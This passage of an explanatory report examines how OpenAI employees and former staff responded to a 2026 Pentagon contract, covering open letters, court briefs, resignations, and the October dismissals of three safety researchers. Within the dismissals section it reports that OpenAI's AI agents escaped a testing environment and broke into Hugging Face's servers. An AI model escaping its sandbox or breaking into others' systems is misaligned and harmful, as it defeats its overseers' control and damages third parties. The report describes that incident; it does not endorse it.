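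Nearly all of this evidence is about Altman. The Anduril leak consisted of employees' own messages, but the 2026 leaks mostly record what Altman told employees. Tom's Guide says he faced "intense questions" at the Tuesday meeting but quotes none of them.

### What employees objected to

The fullest account of the staff's side comes from one current employee, who spoke to CNN anonymously. When Gold reports that "many" employees felt a certain way, this is often that person's impression of their colleagues. An open letter is firmer evidence that at least 96 employees, by Gizmodo's count, were concerned about surveillance and autonomous weapons. They signed it before the deal, so their signatures can't be counted as opposition to the deal itself.

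The leaks contain surprisingly few objections to the substance of the contract. A research scientist who didn't think the deal was "worth it" said so publicly, and the friction over foreign surveillance is known from the leaders' own account of their doubts. CNN's source said that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government while the United States competes with China, and attributed the anger partly to "how it was perceived, how it was communicated, and what the narrative has become". This complaint is milder than the one in the Anduril messages, where employees worried about what the technology would end up doing. Opinion may have shifted in the fifteen months between the two. An employee who is willing to talk to CNN but wants to keep the job may also be more moderate than the angriest colleagues.

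Management conceded one of the employees' complaints when Altman agreed that OpenAI had rushed a very important contract. In his Thursday memo, he had promised talks with the safety teams before a decision, and he announced the deal about a day later. Even if OpenAI consulted those teams properly, they can't have had much time.

Altman's excuse for the haste was that he had been trying to "avoid a much worse outcome". But Hegseth had already announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk by the time Altman announced the deal on Friday night, so the need to prevent that punishment could not justify the rush. OpenAI could still hope that its terms would become a model for a settlement with Anthropic, and Altman asked the Pentagon to offer them to everyone. It is hard to see why that required signing on Friday instead of the following Wednesday, especially since OpenAI was rewriting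 the surveillance language by Monday.

Part of the complaint about secrecy concerned the contract. Nolan reports that OpenAI employees and independent analysts called for outside lawyers to read the whole agreement and share their analysis with worried staff. The request suggests that those employees could not check the full text themselves. It was a sensible compromise, since OpenAI could have kept the contract confidential without asking its staff to rely on management's summary.

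The other complaint is that Altman negotiated secretly while publicly taking Anthropic's side. This is less fair when it comes from employees, because he told them on Thursday that he would seek a deal and on Friday that one was emerging. That gave them some warning, though not enough to influence the decision much. According to Axios's sources, OpenAI's talks about classified use had sped up while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon.

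OpenAI also appeared to be undercutting Anthropic, which many employees "really respect" for standing up to the Pentagon, according to CNN's source. Altman had endorsed Anthropic's limits on Thursday and taken over its role on Friday. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the AI companies could have "closed ranks" but instead let the administration play them off against one another. His argument depends on enough companies being willing to refuse. xAI had already signed up, so the refusal could not have been unanimous, but a joint refusal by the makers of the best models would have left the Pentagon with poor options.

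Altman's messages about saving Anthropic count somewhat in his favour. He wrote at least some of them before anyone knew how the dispute would end, and on 3 March he was still telling staff that he wanted the government to drop the designation. But he was writing to a large workforce in a week when his memos kept reaching reporters, so he may have had outside readers in mind. The messages also show him interested both in rescuing Anthropic and in winning its customer. He apologised for the haste and for how the deal "looked", but did not concede that OpenAI had wronged Anthropic.

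By Tuesday, some employees were instead frustrated that observers were treating Anthropic as heroic, although it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years with little scrutiny. Their complaint is fair, because anyone who objects to AI companies helping to fight wars has little reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI. Multiple reports said that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran operation, according to The Pulse of NH.

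But Anthropic's admirers were mostly praising its refusal to drop two specific limits when the government threatened it. A company can deserve credit for that even if it deserves criticism for the rest. The more direct reply to these admirers is that OpenAI got better limits anyway. One defender quoted in Briefly's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying* thought it "quite likely" that OpenAI's contract gave stronger guarantees than Anthropic had ever had, but admitted not knowing all the details of Anthropic's contract.

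### How employees got Greg Brockman to back down

OpenAI's staff had more obvious success later in 2026, in a dispute about election money unrelated to the Pentagon. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The group had said the couple would give $50 million in all. Brockman called the donation personal, but employees criticised it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation, and he backed out of giving the second $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

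In a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. One employee described the meeting to Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of a blog post on the subject. OpenAI wrote in the published version that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

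Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly, and it came out at the end of September, when The New York Times obtained the message.

Lovely (2026) credits the staff in the headline of a Semafor report that also draws on internal Slack messages, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Brockman's message partly supports this, because he mentioned the effect on employees alongside his decision. No leaked document about the Pentagon deal connects staff feeling to an executive's choice so directly.

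Saying that staff forced Brockman to cancel the second donation may overstate their influence. Leading the Future told the Times in February that the donation would arrive in the first quarter, but it had not arrived when the quarter ended, more than a month before the tense meeting with Lehane. Brockman also said in a May interview, Stan notes, that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, so he may have been losing enthusiasm for it for his own reasons. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that favours tighter safety rules, said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind, but it has an interest in people believing that. Staff most likely helped turn a late payment into a cancelled one, though the phrase "at this time" leaves him free to pay later.

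Employees may also have influenced OpenAI's own policy. They had said they were disappointed that the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Transformer reports that within weeks OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. The timing is consistent with staff influence, but outside critics or OpenAI's reading of state politics could also explain the change.

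The June blog post pleased several employees, but it left out key details of Lehane's part in setting up Leading the Future. In May, the head of an affiliated group had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his funders, but OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money.

Not everyone was satisfied. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance in July. They are a tiny fraction of OpenAI's staff, but their average donation of about $30,000 is good evidence that they felt strongly.

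OpenAI's employees might not have been able to stop the Pentagon deal even if they had pushed as hard as they did on Brockman. He could keep his $25 million without breaking a contract or costing the company anything. OpenAI would have had to back out of a signed agreement for classified work with a government that had just punished a competitor for refusing. The staff also had months to persuade Brockman, but only about a day between Altman's Thursday memo and his announcement of the Pentagon deal.

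## Open letters and public statements by current employees

On 26 February 2026, a day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" went online, and staff at OpenAI and Google began signing it. The signatories wanted the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Anthropic was defending the same two limits. The request did not extend to OpenAI's other military work.

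The title refers to the companies' bargaining position. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the letter said that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI during its dispute with Anthropic. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's complaint about attempts to divide the companies. The worry was reasonable, because if OpenAI expects Google to give in, it gains little by refusing. The Pentagon will get what it wants anyway, and OpenAI will lose the contract. Google can reason the same way about OpenAI. A letter signed by employees of both companies might have made each company more confident that the other would hold out. But xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI was negotiating its own deal.

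The organisers did not work for either company. They let people sign anonymously, and about half did, Engadget reported. Lee (2026) wrote that former employees could sign too, but the totals for each company covered only people the organisers had confirmed as current employees, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). These checks make the totals fairly trustworthy, although outsiders cannot verify anonymous signatures. Anonymity also makes the totals more informative about opinion, because employees who agreed with the letter but feared for their jobs could sign without their managers finding out, if they trusted the organisers with proof of where they worked.

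### How many people signed

The number of OpenAI signatories to the open letter supporting Anthropic's stand on the Pentagon doubled between Friday 27 February and Saturday 28 February, then almost stopped growing. Silberling (2026), in *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*, gave a count from Friday, shortly before the Pentagon's deadline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* gave the highest exact figure for OpenAI, 96. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that Google and OpenAI had nearly 900 signatories between them by 10 March.

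| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Google | Both | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 47 | 176 | 223 | Lee |
| 27 February, shortly before the deadline | Over 60 | Over 300 | Over 360 | Silberling |
| 28 February | 93 | 573 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| Early March | 96 | – | – | Gizmodo |
| 10 March | – | – | Nearly 900 | Nolan |

TechRadar put the total at "almost a thousand", which may be the same number rounded up. If the number of OpenAI signatories stayed near 100, about 800 of the signatories in March came from Google.

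Gizmodo wrote that all 96 OpenAI employees signed before the company announced its deal, but that can't be quite right if the count was 93 the next day. About 30 of OpenAI's signatures came after Silberling's count, in the hours before and after the announcement, so some of those employees may have signed because of the deal.

A late signature is hard to interpret. OpenAI's leaders said they had done what the letter asked, since their red lines ruled out both uses. An employee who signed on Saturday might have thought the company had given in, or might have wanted to hold it to its promise.

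OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, according to press reports in March 2026, so the 96 signatories were about 2.1% of its staff. Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Lee, and its 573 signatories on 28 February were 0.3% of them. OpenAI employees were therefore about seven times as likely to sign. Much of that gap probably exists because many Google employees have little to do with AI models, so a comparison with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, would be fairer.

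Still, 2.1% is low for OpenAI. In November 2023, after the board fired Altman, 738 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. OpenAI's staff will evidently sign letters in large numbers when they care enough and think it is safe. But in 2023 they were siding with their chief executive, and someone who refused to sign would have stood out far more than someone who did. In 2026 they were pressuring management over a contract it was trying to win.

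Fear explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because employees could sign anonymously and Altman had endorsed the same limits. His endorsement may also have kept the numbers down, since an employee who heard on Friday that he agreed with Anthropic could reasonably conclude that a letter was unnecessary. The letter had been online for only a day or so when OpenAI announced its deal, which made the request that the company "continue to refuse" out of date. Some employees may have first heard of the letter when it no longer seemed worth signing.

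At least 2% of OpenAI's staff cared enough about the two limits to sign within a few days, and more surely agreed with them, since even the company's leaders said they did. We can't infer from this whether the other 98% were happy with the Pentagon's demands or silently supported the protest. OpenAI's management faced nothing like the revolt of 2023, and it could presumably run the company without the 96 signers, unless many of them held jobs that were unusually hard to fill.

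### The letter to the Pentagon

Many OpenAI employees, including vice-presidents and department heads, also signed a letter urging the Pentagon to withdraw its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Gizmodo, which did not name the executives. Some coverage confuses this letter with "We Will Not Be Divided". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, describes one letter that both backed Anthropic's refusal and opposed the designation. But "We Will Not Be Divided" went online while the designation was still a threat, before Hegseth announced it.

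A much wider group also signed the letter to the Pentagon. The signatories called themselves "founders, engineers, investors, and executives in the American technology industry", and some worked at IBM, Slack and the coding company Cursor, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. One signatory reposted the letter on a forum for effective altruists as *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress* and suggested that others might want to sign it.

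They argued that the government should not punish a company for refusing changes to a contract. If it did, they said, every technology company would learn to accept whatever the government demanded. They wanted the Pentagon to settle the dispute through normal commercial channels and Congress to examine whether using such powers against an American company was appropriate.

The argument is about retaliation and applies whatever the company refused to do, so even someone who thought Anthropic's limits were foolish could have signed this. The vice-presidents who signed were not defying Altman, who on 28 February publicly called the designation "a very bad decision" and said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it. OpenAI also had an interest in the matter, because it had just signed a contract containing its own red lines and might one day have to refuse a Pentagon request.

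A third appeal that week came from labour unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that the groups asked the three companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands if "they or the frontier labs they invest in" signed further contracts. The appeal indirectly concerned OpenAI's staff because Microsoft invests in OpenAI.

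### The court briefs

On Monday 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, 37 employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief on its side, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. An amicus brief is a submission from people who are not parties to a case but want to influence the court. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket gives the date as 13 March, which may be when the court accepted the brief.)

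Nolan reported that the employees said they were signing in a personal capacity. The best-known was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The OpenAI signatories included Grant Birkinbine, a security engineer; Leo Gao, a member of the technical staff; and Zach Parent, a forward deployed engineer. Forward deployed engineers usually work closely with customers, and OpenAI has said they will help monitor how the Pentagon uses its models, although Parent may not be involved in that contract.

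Far fewer people signed the brief than the open letter, but each signature is stronger evidence of the signer's views. These employees told a federal court, under their own names, that the government had abused its power, and they did so while their employers were seeking or carrying out government work. Still, 37 people are too few to represent either company's workforce.

OpenAI and Google workers argued in an amicus brief that Anthropic was right to worry about mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, that the government had used its power arbitrarily, and that this would hurt the whole American AI industry. They also supported Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order, which would pause the government's action during the case. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* that they called contractual limits on the use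 of AI a "vital safeguard".

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation later that month. She noted that many outside briefs had described harm to the public interest, including a chilling effect on open discussion of AI safety. Her remark suggests that such briefs had some influence, but it does not show how much the employees' contribution mattered.

OpenAI and Google employees returned to the case in June to support Anthropic's argument that the government had acted arbitrarily. They warned the California court about the risks of lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026). So at least some OpenAI staff were still willing to side with Anthropic more than three months after OpenAI replaced it at the Pentagon.

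An employee could have signed both letters and the brief without opposing OpenAI's deal or wanting the company to change anything. Such an employee might believe that the government should not punish a supplier for refusing its terms, and also that OpenAI got terms good enough to accept. Within a few days, Altman himself endorsed Anthropic's limits, condemned its punishment and signed with the Pentagon.

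Conversely, someone who objects to all military AI might despise OpenAI's contract but have signed nothing, because they feel little sympathy for Anthropic, which also supplies the military.

Gao backed Anthropic in court and criticised OpenAI's contract in public. Only the public criticism is direct evidence of his view of the contract.

### What employees said under their own names

Gao works on alignment, which means making AI models act in line with people's intentions and values. In a post on X, he criticised OpenAI for allowing the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to make it look as though there were further restrictions, Kahn reported. If Gao was right, OpenAI had accepted the terms Anthropic turned down and then misdescribed them.

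Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, was milder. On Monday 2 March he wrote that he personally didn't think the deal was "worth it". This sounds as if he was weighing its benefits against its harms. He could have believed that the safeguards were real but that the damage to OpenAI's reputation, or to its relations with Anthropic, was too great. According to Gold, he later described the internal discussion as "overwhelming" but said he was "incredibly proud" to work at a company where people could speak their minds. He may well have meant it, though he also had reason to say so after criticising his employer in public.

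Both men posted before Altman announced new language on domestic surveillance on Monday evening, so their posts concern the first version of the contract. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, responded to the new version by saying she wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyse it. She then reposted legal analyses from both sides, some supporting OpenAI's claim to have strengthened its red lines and others dismissing the wording as "weasel language", Gold reported. Wang's request shows that at least one safety employee was unwilling to rely on the company's own reading of its contract, but not that she opposed the deal.

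The deal's most prominent defenders had a role in explaining it. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, and Boaz Barak, who works on alignment and safety, answered questions on X alongside Altman over the weekend. The Information reported that all three also tried to calm employees.

This makes their support less surprising than criticism from someone like Gao, who had nothing obvious to gain at work by posting, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong. Other employees who liked the deal had less reason to post about it because management was already making their case, so a count of posts would probably exaggerate the share of critics.

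Mulligan claimed that OpenAI's deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". The employee who thought it "quite likely" that OpenAI had obtained stronger guarantees made a similar but more cautious comparison. Mulligan argued that Anthropic had supplied the military with models that had some of their usual safeguards reduced or removed, so it had to rely mainly on its usage policy, which she said guarantees nothing on its own. She said OpenAI would also have its safety stack, cloud-only deployment and its own experts involved in important uses.

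This argument has some merit, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and so would have found it very hard to notice if someone broke its rules. A classifier that blocks a forbidden request could do more good than a contract clause that nobody can check. But a classifier can enforce a rule only if its makers have defined what the rule forbids. Kahn reported that people pressed OpenAI on whether analysts could use its models to track Americans with location data bought from private companies. Mulligan answered that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying such data, although the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Her answer left it unclear whether analysing the data would count as mass surveillance.

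Barak said that people at Anthropic seemed to have had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since any technology company would be somewhat at the mercy of the Pentagon's interpretation. He was defending the deal, but he and Gao both doubted that contract wording could restrain the Pentagon very much. Gao therefore distrusted the restrictions OpenAI was advertising, while Barak wanted to put more effort into other kinds of safeguard. Their disagreement depends heavily on how well the safety stack works on a classified network, which the independent lawyers Wang asked for could not have told her.

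## Resignations, dismissals and the views of former staff

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware, is the only OpenAI employee known to have resigned because of the 2026 Pentagon agreement. She announced her resignation on 7 March, eight days after the deal.

### Caitlin Kalinowski

In her announcement on X, Kalinowski accepted that AI has a place in national security, but wrote that spying on Americans without a judge's oversight and letting machines kill without a human's approval were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". In a later post she called this "a governance concern first and foremost", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). She also said OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026).

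Her career at OpenAI fits that account. She joined from Meta in November 2024, ten months after OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, and stayed through the Anduril partnership, the Pentagon prototype contract and the agreement to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Someone who opposed all military work would not have taken the job, or would have had several earlier chances to leave.

Her complaint about haste is hard to dispute. Altman said the deal was "definitely rushed", and OpenAI was still changing the surveillance terms three days after announcing it. She may have expected more deliberation to produce stricter terms, or she may have thought that a company should not settle such questions in a day, even if it settles them well. Altman had apologised for the rush five days before she announced her resignation, so either the apology didn't satisfy her or she had already decided to go.

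OpenAI replied that the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and described its red lines as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). It added that people have strong views on these issues and that it would keep discussing them with employees and others, but it did not address her point about process in this reply.

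The reply also made the red lines sound stricter than they are. OpenAI had ruled out *mass* domestic surveillance and *directing* autonomous weapons. Kalinowski's first line was stricter than OpenAI's because it also covered spying on a single American without a judge's approval, which is not mass surveillance. She could therefore have accepted everything OpenAI said about its red lines and still thought they left out something important.

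Two days after Kalinowski resigned, OpenAI corrected reports about her job. Several outlets had called her its robotics chief, and The Next Web wrote that she had joined to lead robotics and consumer hardware. OpenAI said that Aditya Ramesh leads the robotics division and Peter Welinder leads consumer hardware, while Kalinowski handled hardware and operations within robotics and was not a researcher. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) includes the full statement.

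The correction was worth making, though it served OpenAI's interests. She was still a senior figure, and The Next Web credits her with building up a San Francisco laboratory where about 100 people collected data to train a robotic arm on household tasks. OpenAI told Engadget that it had no plans to replace her. But nothing suggests that she took part in the Pentagon talks or read the whole contract. Her resignation is therefore good evidence that an experienced manager found the process unacceptable, but much weaker evidence about what the contract allows.

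### Who else left because of the deal?

The Wall Street Journal reported that at least two high-level employees had resigned since the deal, "citing values and principles". The second was Max Schwarzer, a vice-president of research, who resigned on 3 March to join Anthropic. Low (2026) reposted the full article on a blog as *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage*.

Schwarzer wrote in his announcement that he had been thinking about returning to technical research "for quite some time", that many of the people he most trusted had moved to Anthropic, and that he was impressed by its "talent, research taste and values". He did not mention the Pentagon, but he looked forward to supporting his friends at Anthropic "at this important time", which may refer to the dispute with the Pentagon. exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026)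 quotes the post at length.

The Journal's wording is accurate, since Schwarzer did cite values, but he listed them after talent and research taste. He was also praising Anthropic's values, which people had admired for years before this dispute. Senior people rarely arrange a move to a competitor in four days, so he had probably been considering it before OpenAI signed. The deal may have prompted his final decision, or affected only when he announced it. Fortune was more careful, counting "at least one staffer" lost over the controversy and naming only Kalinowski.

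The claim grew as other outlets repeated it. Nasha Niva's *Confrontation with the Pentagon intensified competition among leading artificial intelligence developers* (2026), a summary of the Journal's report, cited "the departure of key researchers" as proof that Altman's efforts to calm his staff had not always worked. According to OpenAI, Kalinowski was not a researcher, and Schwarzer never said the deal had upset him.

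The Journal's article describes a departure from Anthropic that was not fully explained at first. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left in February, saying that he wanted to explore a poetry degree, and wrote to colleagues that the world was in peril from AI. The Journal had previously reported that he left partly because Anthropic had changed a long-held safety policy. Schwarzer could also have had an unstated reason for leaving, and if it was the Pentagon deal, the count of one resignation over the deal is too low. Other employees may have left quietly that spring for the same reason. But such cases cannot be counted without evidence, and a departure that would have happened anyway is not evidence of a reaction to the deal.

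Even if both are counted, two resignations are few for a company of about 4,500 people. Amodei has said OpenAI lost "several dozen" employees to Meta in the summer of 2025, when Meta was offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. He is a competitor and was boasting about his own staff's loyalty, but if he is roughly right, far more people left OpenAI for Meta's money than over the Pentagon deal.

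That comparison is a little unfair to the people who stayed. Employees who left for Meta became richer, whereas those who resign on principle usually give up money, colleagues and any chance of changing the company from the inside. An employee who hated the deal could sensibly have stayed to press for better safeguards. The lack of resignations shows that few employees found the deal intolerable, but many may still have disliked it.

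### Sarah Shoker's case against vague policies

The most detailed criticism from a former employee came from Sarah Shoker, who left OpenAI in June 2025, before the classified deal. She had joined in 2021 and led the geopolitics team for about three years, and colleagues often asked her for feedback on the company's rules about military use. She published *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* as news of the deal was coming out.

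Shoker argued that the leading AI companies have no coherent policy on military use. Their published rules are "vague by design" and change often, which preserves what she called "optionality" for executives. If the rules don't clearly forbid a use, executives can approve it later without announcing that they have changed their minds.

Shoker's main example was a Pentagon trial of drone swarms. On 12 February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the trial was using OpenAI's open-source models, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that any such use had to comply with the company's usage policy, which bans using the service to develop or use weapons. According to Shoker, the model's job was to turn spoken commands into digital ones. Whether that breaks the rule depends on whether the model counts as part of the weapon or as separate software connected to it. OpenAI could defend either answer, so the public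 learned almost nothing from the spokesperson's assurance.

Like Suchman in 2024, she thought it was a mistake to separate the software from the weapon. She wrote that the trigger is the "least AIish component" of an autonomous weapon. She advised readers to be suspicious whenever a company says its technology isn't used for "offensive" or "kinetic" purposes.

Shoker noticed that OpenAI's statement on the classified deal promised its technology would not "direct" autonomous weapons. She expected the company to accept its models being part of such a weapon and then look for an acceptable role for them. She also asked whether agreeing to "all lawful purposes" had changed the rules for the drone trial.

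Employees at several AI companies had asked her whether the lawful-use standard was strong enough to prevent misuse. She told them that it depends on how officials interpret the law, which they have sometimes done very generously. She mentioned the Bush administration's legal memos on torture and the Obama administration's decision to exclude some civilians from its count of those killed in drone strikes. In her view, an employee has to decide whether to trust the company's leaders to respond well if something goes wrong.

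Shoker made a similar point about surveillance in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Kate Waters, had said the Pentagon could not use the system to analyse Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way", and that the agreement did not permit "unconstrained monitoring". Shoker replied that so many modifying words made this "not a complete prohibition". If the Pentagon later did something legal but alarming without the knowledge of OpenAI's leaders, she said, the wording would mean that the leaders had not lied to their staff.

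OpenAI has a reasonable answer to part of this. A complete ban on analysing Americans' data would stop the Pentagon from using ChatGPT to handle its own payroll, so the rule needs qualifiers. But Waters did not define them. "Bulk" could mean a thousand people or ten million, so employees could not tell whether the company had kept its promise.

"Vague by design" is also a claim about motive, which Shoker did not prove. She said she was drawing only on public reporting, so she offered no internal memo asking for looser wording. A policy can be vague simply because nobody can foresee every use of a new technology. But she saw several revisions from inside the company, and the January 2024 edit, which left the rules for armed forces less clear, fits her description. Her argument also doesn't depend much on motive, because a rule gives executives the same freedom whether it is vague by accident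 or on purpose.

Shoker's last argument was that outsiders may be unable to find out how a military uses language models in a war. The models are hard to interpret, defence and intelligence agencies keep secrets as a matter of policy, and conflict zones are full of confusion and disinformation. With all three problems combined, as she put it, "It's black boxes all the way down." If an airstrike kills a family, an investigator may not be able to learn whether a model was involved or, if it was, why it gave the answer it did. This problem is serious but not specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models ran on the same classified networks, and even a perfectly clear usage policy would not have opened those networks to the public.

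She had reservations about Anthropic's position. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons only because present models are unreliable, which she considered less restrictive than existing American policy. That objection may disappear as models improve. She wanted the public to see much more of what companies supply to the military, because democracy cannot rely on "the goodwill of CEOs".

### Other former staff

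Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was harsher about the company's honesty. He wrote on X that OpenAI employees' "default assumption" should be that the company had "caved + framed it as not caving", and that it had hurt Anthropic while claiming to help. Field quotes the full post, which opens with a clause saying that Brundage was relying on what outside lawyers and the Pentagon were saying. City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash* omits that clause, which makes him sound more certain than he was.

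Brundage was telling employees whom to believe until they saw better evidence. That was fair advice at the time, because the Pentagon had just rejected Anthropic's limits and a Trump administration official, Jeremy Lewin, said that OpenAI had accepted a compromise Anthropic had refused. But Brundage, like Shoker, had left OpenAI and could not check his assumption against the contract.

Amodei is also a former OpenAI researcher. Fortune reported that he called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" in the leaked memo for which he later apologised. He knew the Pentagon's demands better than any other former employee, but his opinion of OpenAI's motives deserves little weight because he wrote the memo on the day the company he ran lost the contract.

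None of these critics said OpenAI should refuse to work with the military, so citing them as opponents of military AI in general misrepresents them. Kalinowski saw a role for AI in national security, Amodei had sold models to the Pentagon, Shoker asked for openness, and Brundage's complaint was about candour and the treatment of Anthropic. Their objections concerned the terms, speed and honesty of one agreement.

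No former member of the safety or policy staff appears to have defended the deal in public. The best-known defenders, such as Boaz Barak and Katrina Mulligan, still worked at OpenAI. This probably reflects who speaks up more than what former staff believe. People who leave a company are more likely than average to disagree with it, reporters look for critics, and a former employee who thought the deal was fine had little reason to say so publicly.

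Former staff can speak more freely than current ones, but confidentiality agreements can stop them from revealing what they saw at work, and non-disparagement terms may keep some of them quiet altogether. Kalinowski, Shoker and Brundage still criticised OpenAI. None of them published an internal document or described a specific conversation about the deal, so readers have to take their judgement partly on trust.

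### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. In March, Wang had asked for independent lawyers to analyse the Pentagon contract.

No known report or statement, including any from OpenAI or Wang, connects the dismissals to the Pentagon deal. The three former employees do not mention the Pentagon in their letter about their dismissal, although evidence of retaliation would have helped their case. Wang's request was mild, she made it seven months earlier, and she kept her job while the argument over the deal was fiercest.

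The dispute was about how they had handled information. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI allowed two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate for six days. Korbak was METR's technical contact and Balesni also worked on the investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

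OpenAI said all three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not published the details.

On 8 October the three published their own account, a four-page letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and said they did not believe they had overstepped their roles by talking to outsiders.

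- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
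- **Wang** said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The three dismissed employees' accounts are specific and OpenAI's is not, which makes theirs easier to believe. But they are describing their own conduct, and OpenAI told NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Employers often keep such details private, sometimes to protect the people they have dismissed. Deliberately reading an executive's email would be serious at any company. Wang's explanation would be a good defence if the facts are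 as she says, but an outsider can't tell which side is right.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", but the law probably doesn't treat the dismissed employees as whistleblowers. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, explained that California protects employees who report problems inside their company, to the government or to law enforcement, but not those who report them to private organisations or the press. He added that this did not make the firings right, and that he would withhold judgement until more was known.

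The dismissals matter to the debate over military work mainly because they may discourage remaining staff from speaking up. Wang wrote that the message to OpenAI's staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". According to OpenAI, a research leader had told staff in a memo the day before that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

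Employees may become more cautious even if OpenAI's version is correct, because someone who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it too. But Wang and her colleagues no longer worked there when they described the mood, and nobody has surveyed the staff. The number of employees who sign future petitions may offer a rough test. In July, before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees signed a call to slow the development of the most advanced AI, according to Korbak and colleagues. That is about four times as many as signed the February letter on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A sharp fall in signatures on the next petition would support Wang's warning, though it could also mean that fewer people agreed with the petition.

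OpenAI fired the three employees in the autumn, after the Pentagon deal, so fear of being fired like them cannot explain why so few staff protested against the deal in March. That fear could affect the next dispute over classified work, when employees with concerns will have few people they can tell. Outside safety groups generally have no right to see classified material, and Bullock's account suggests that the law would not protect an employee who went to them anyway. The law does protect employees who report to the government, but the government is also OpenAI's customer for this work.

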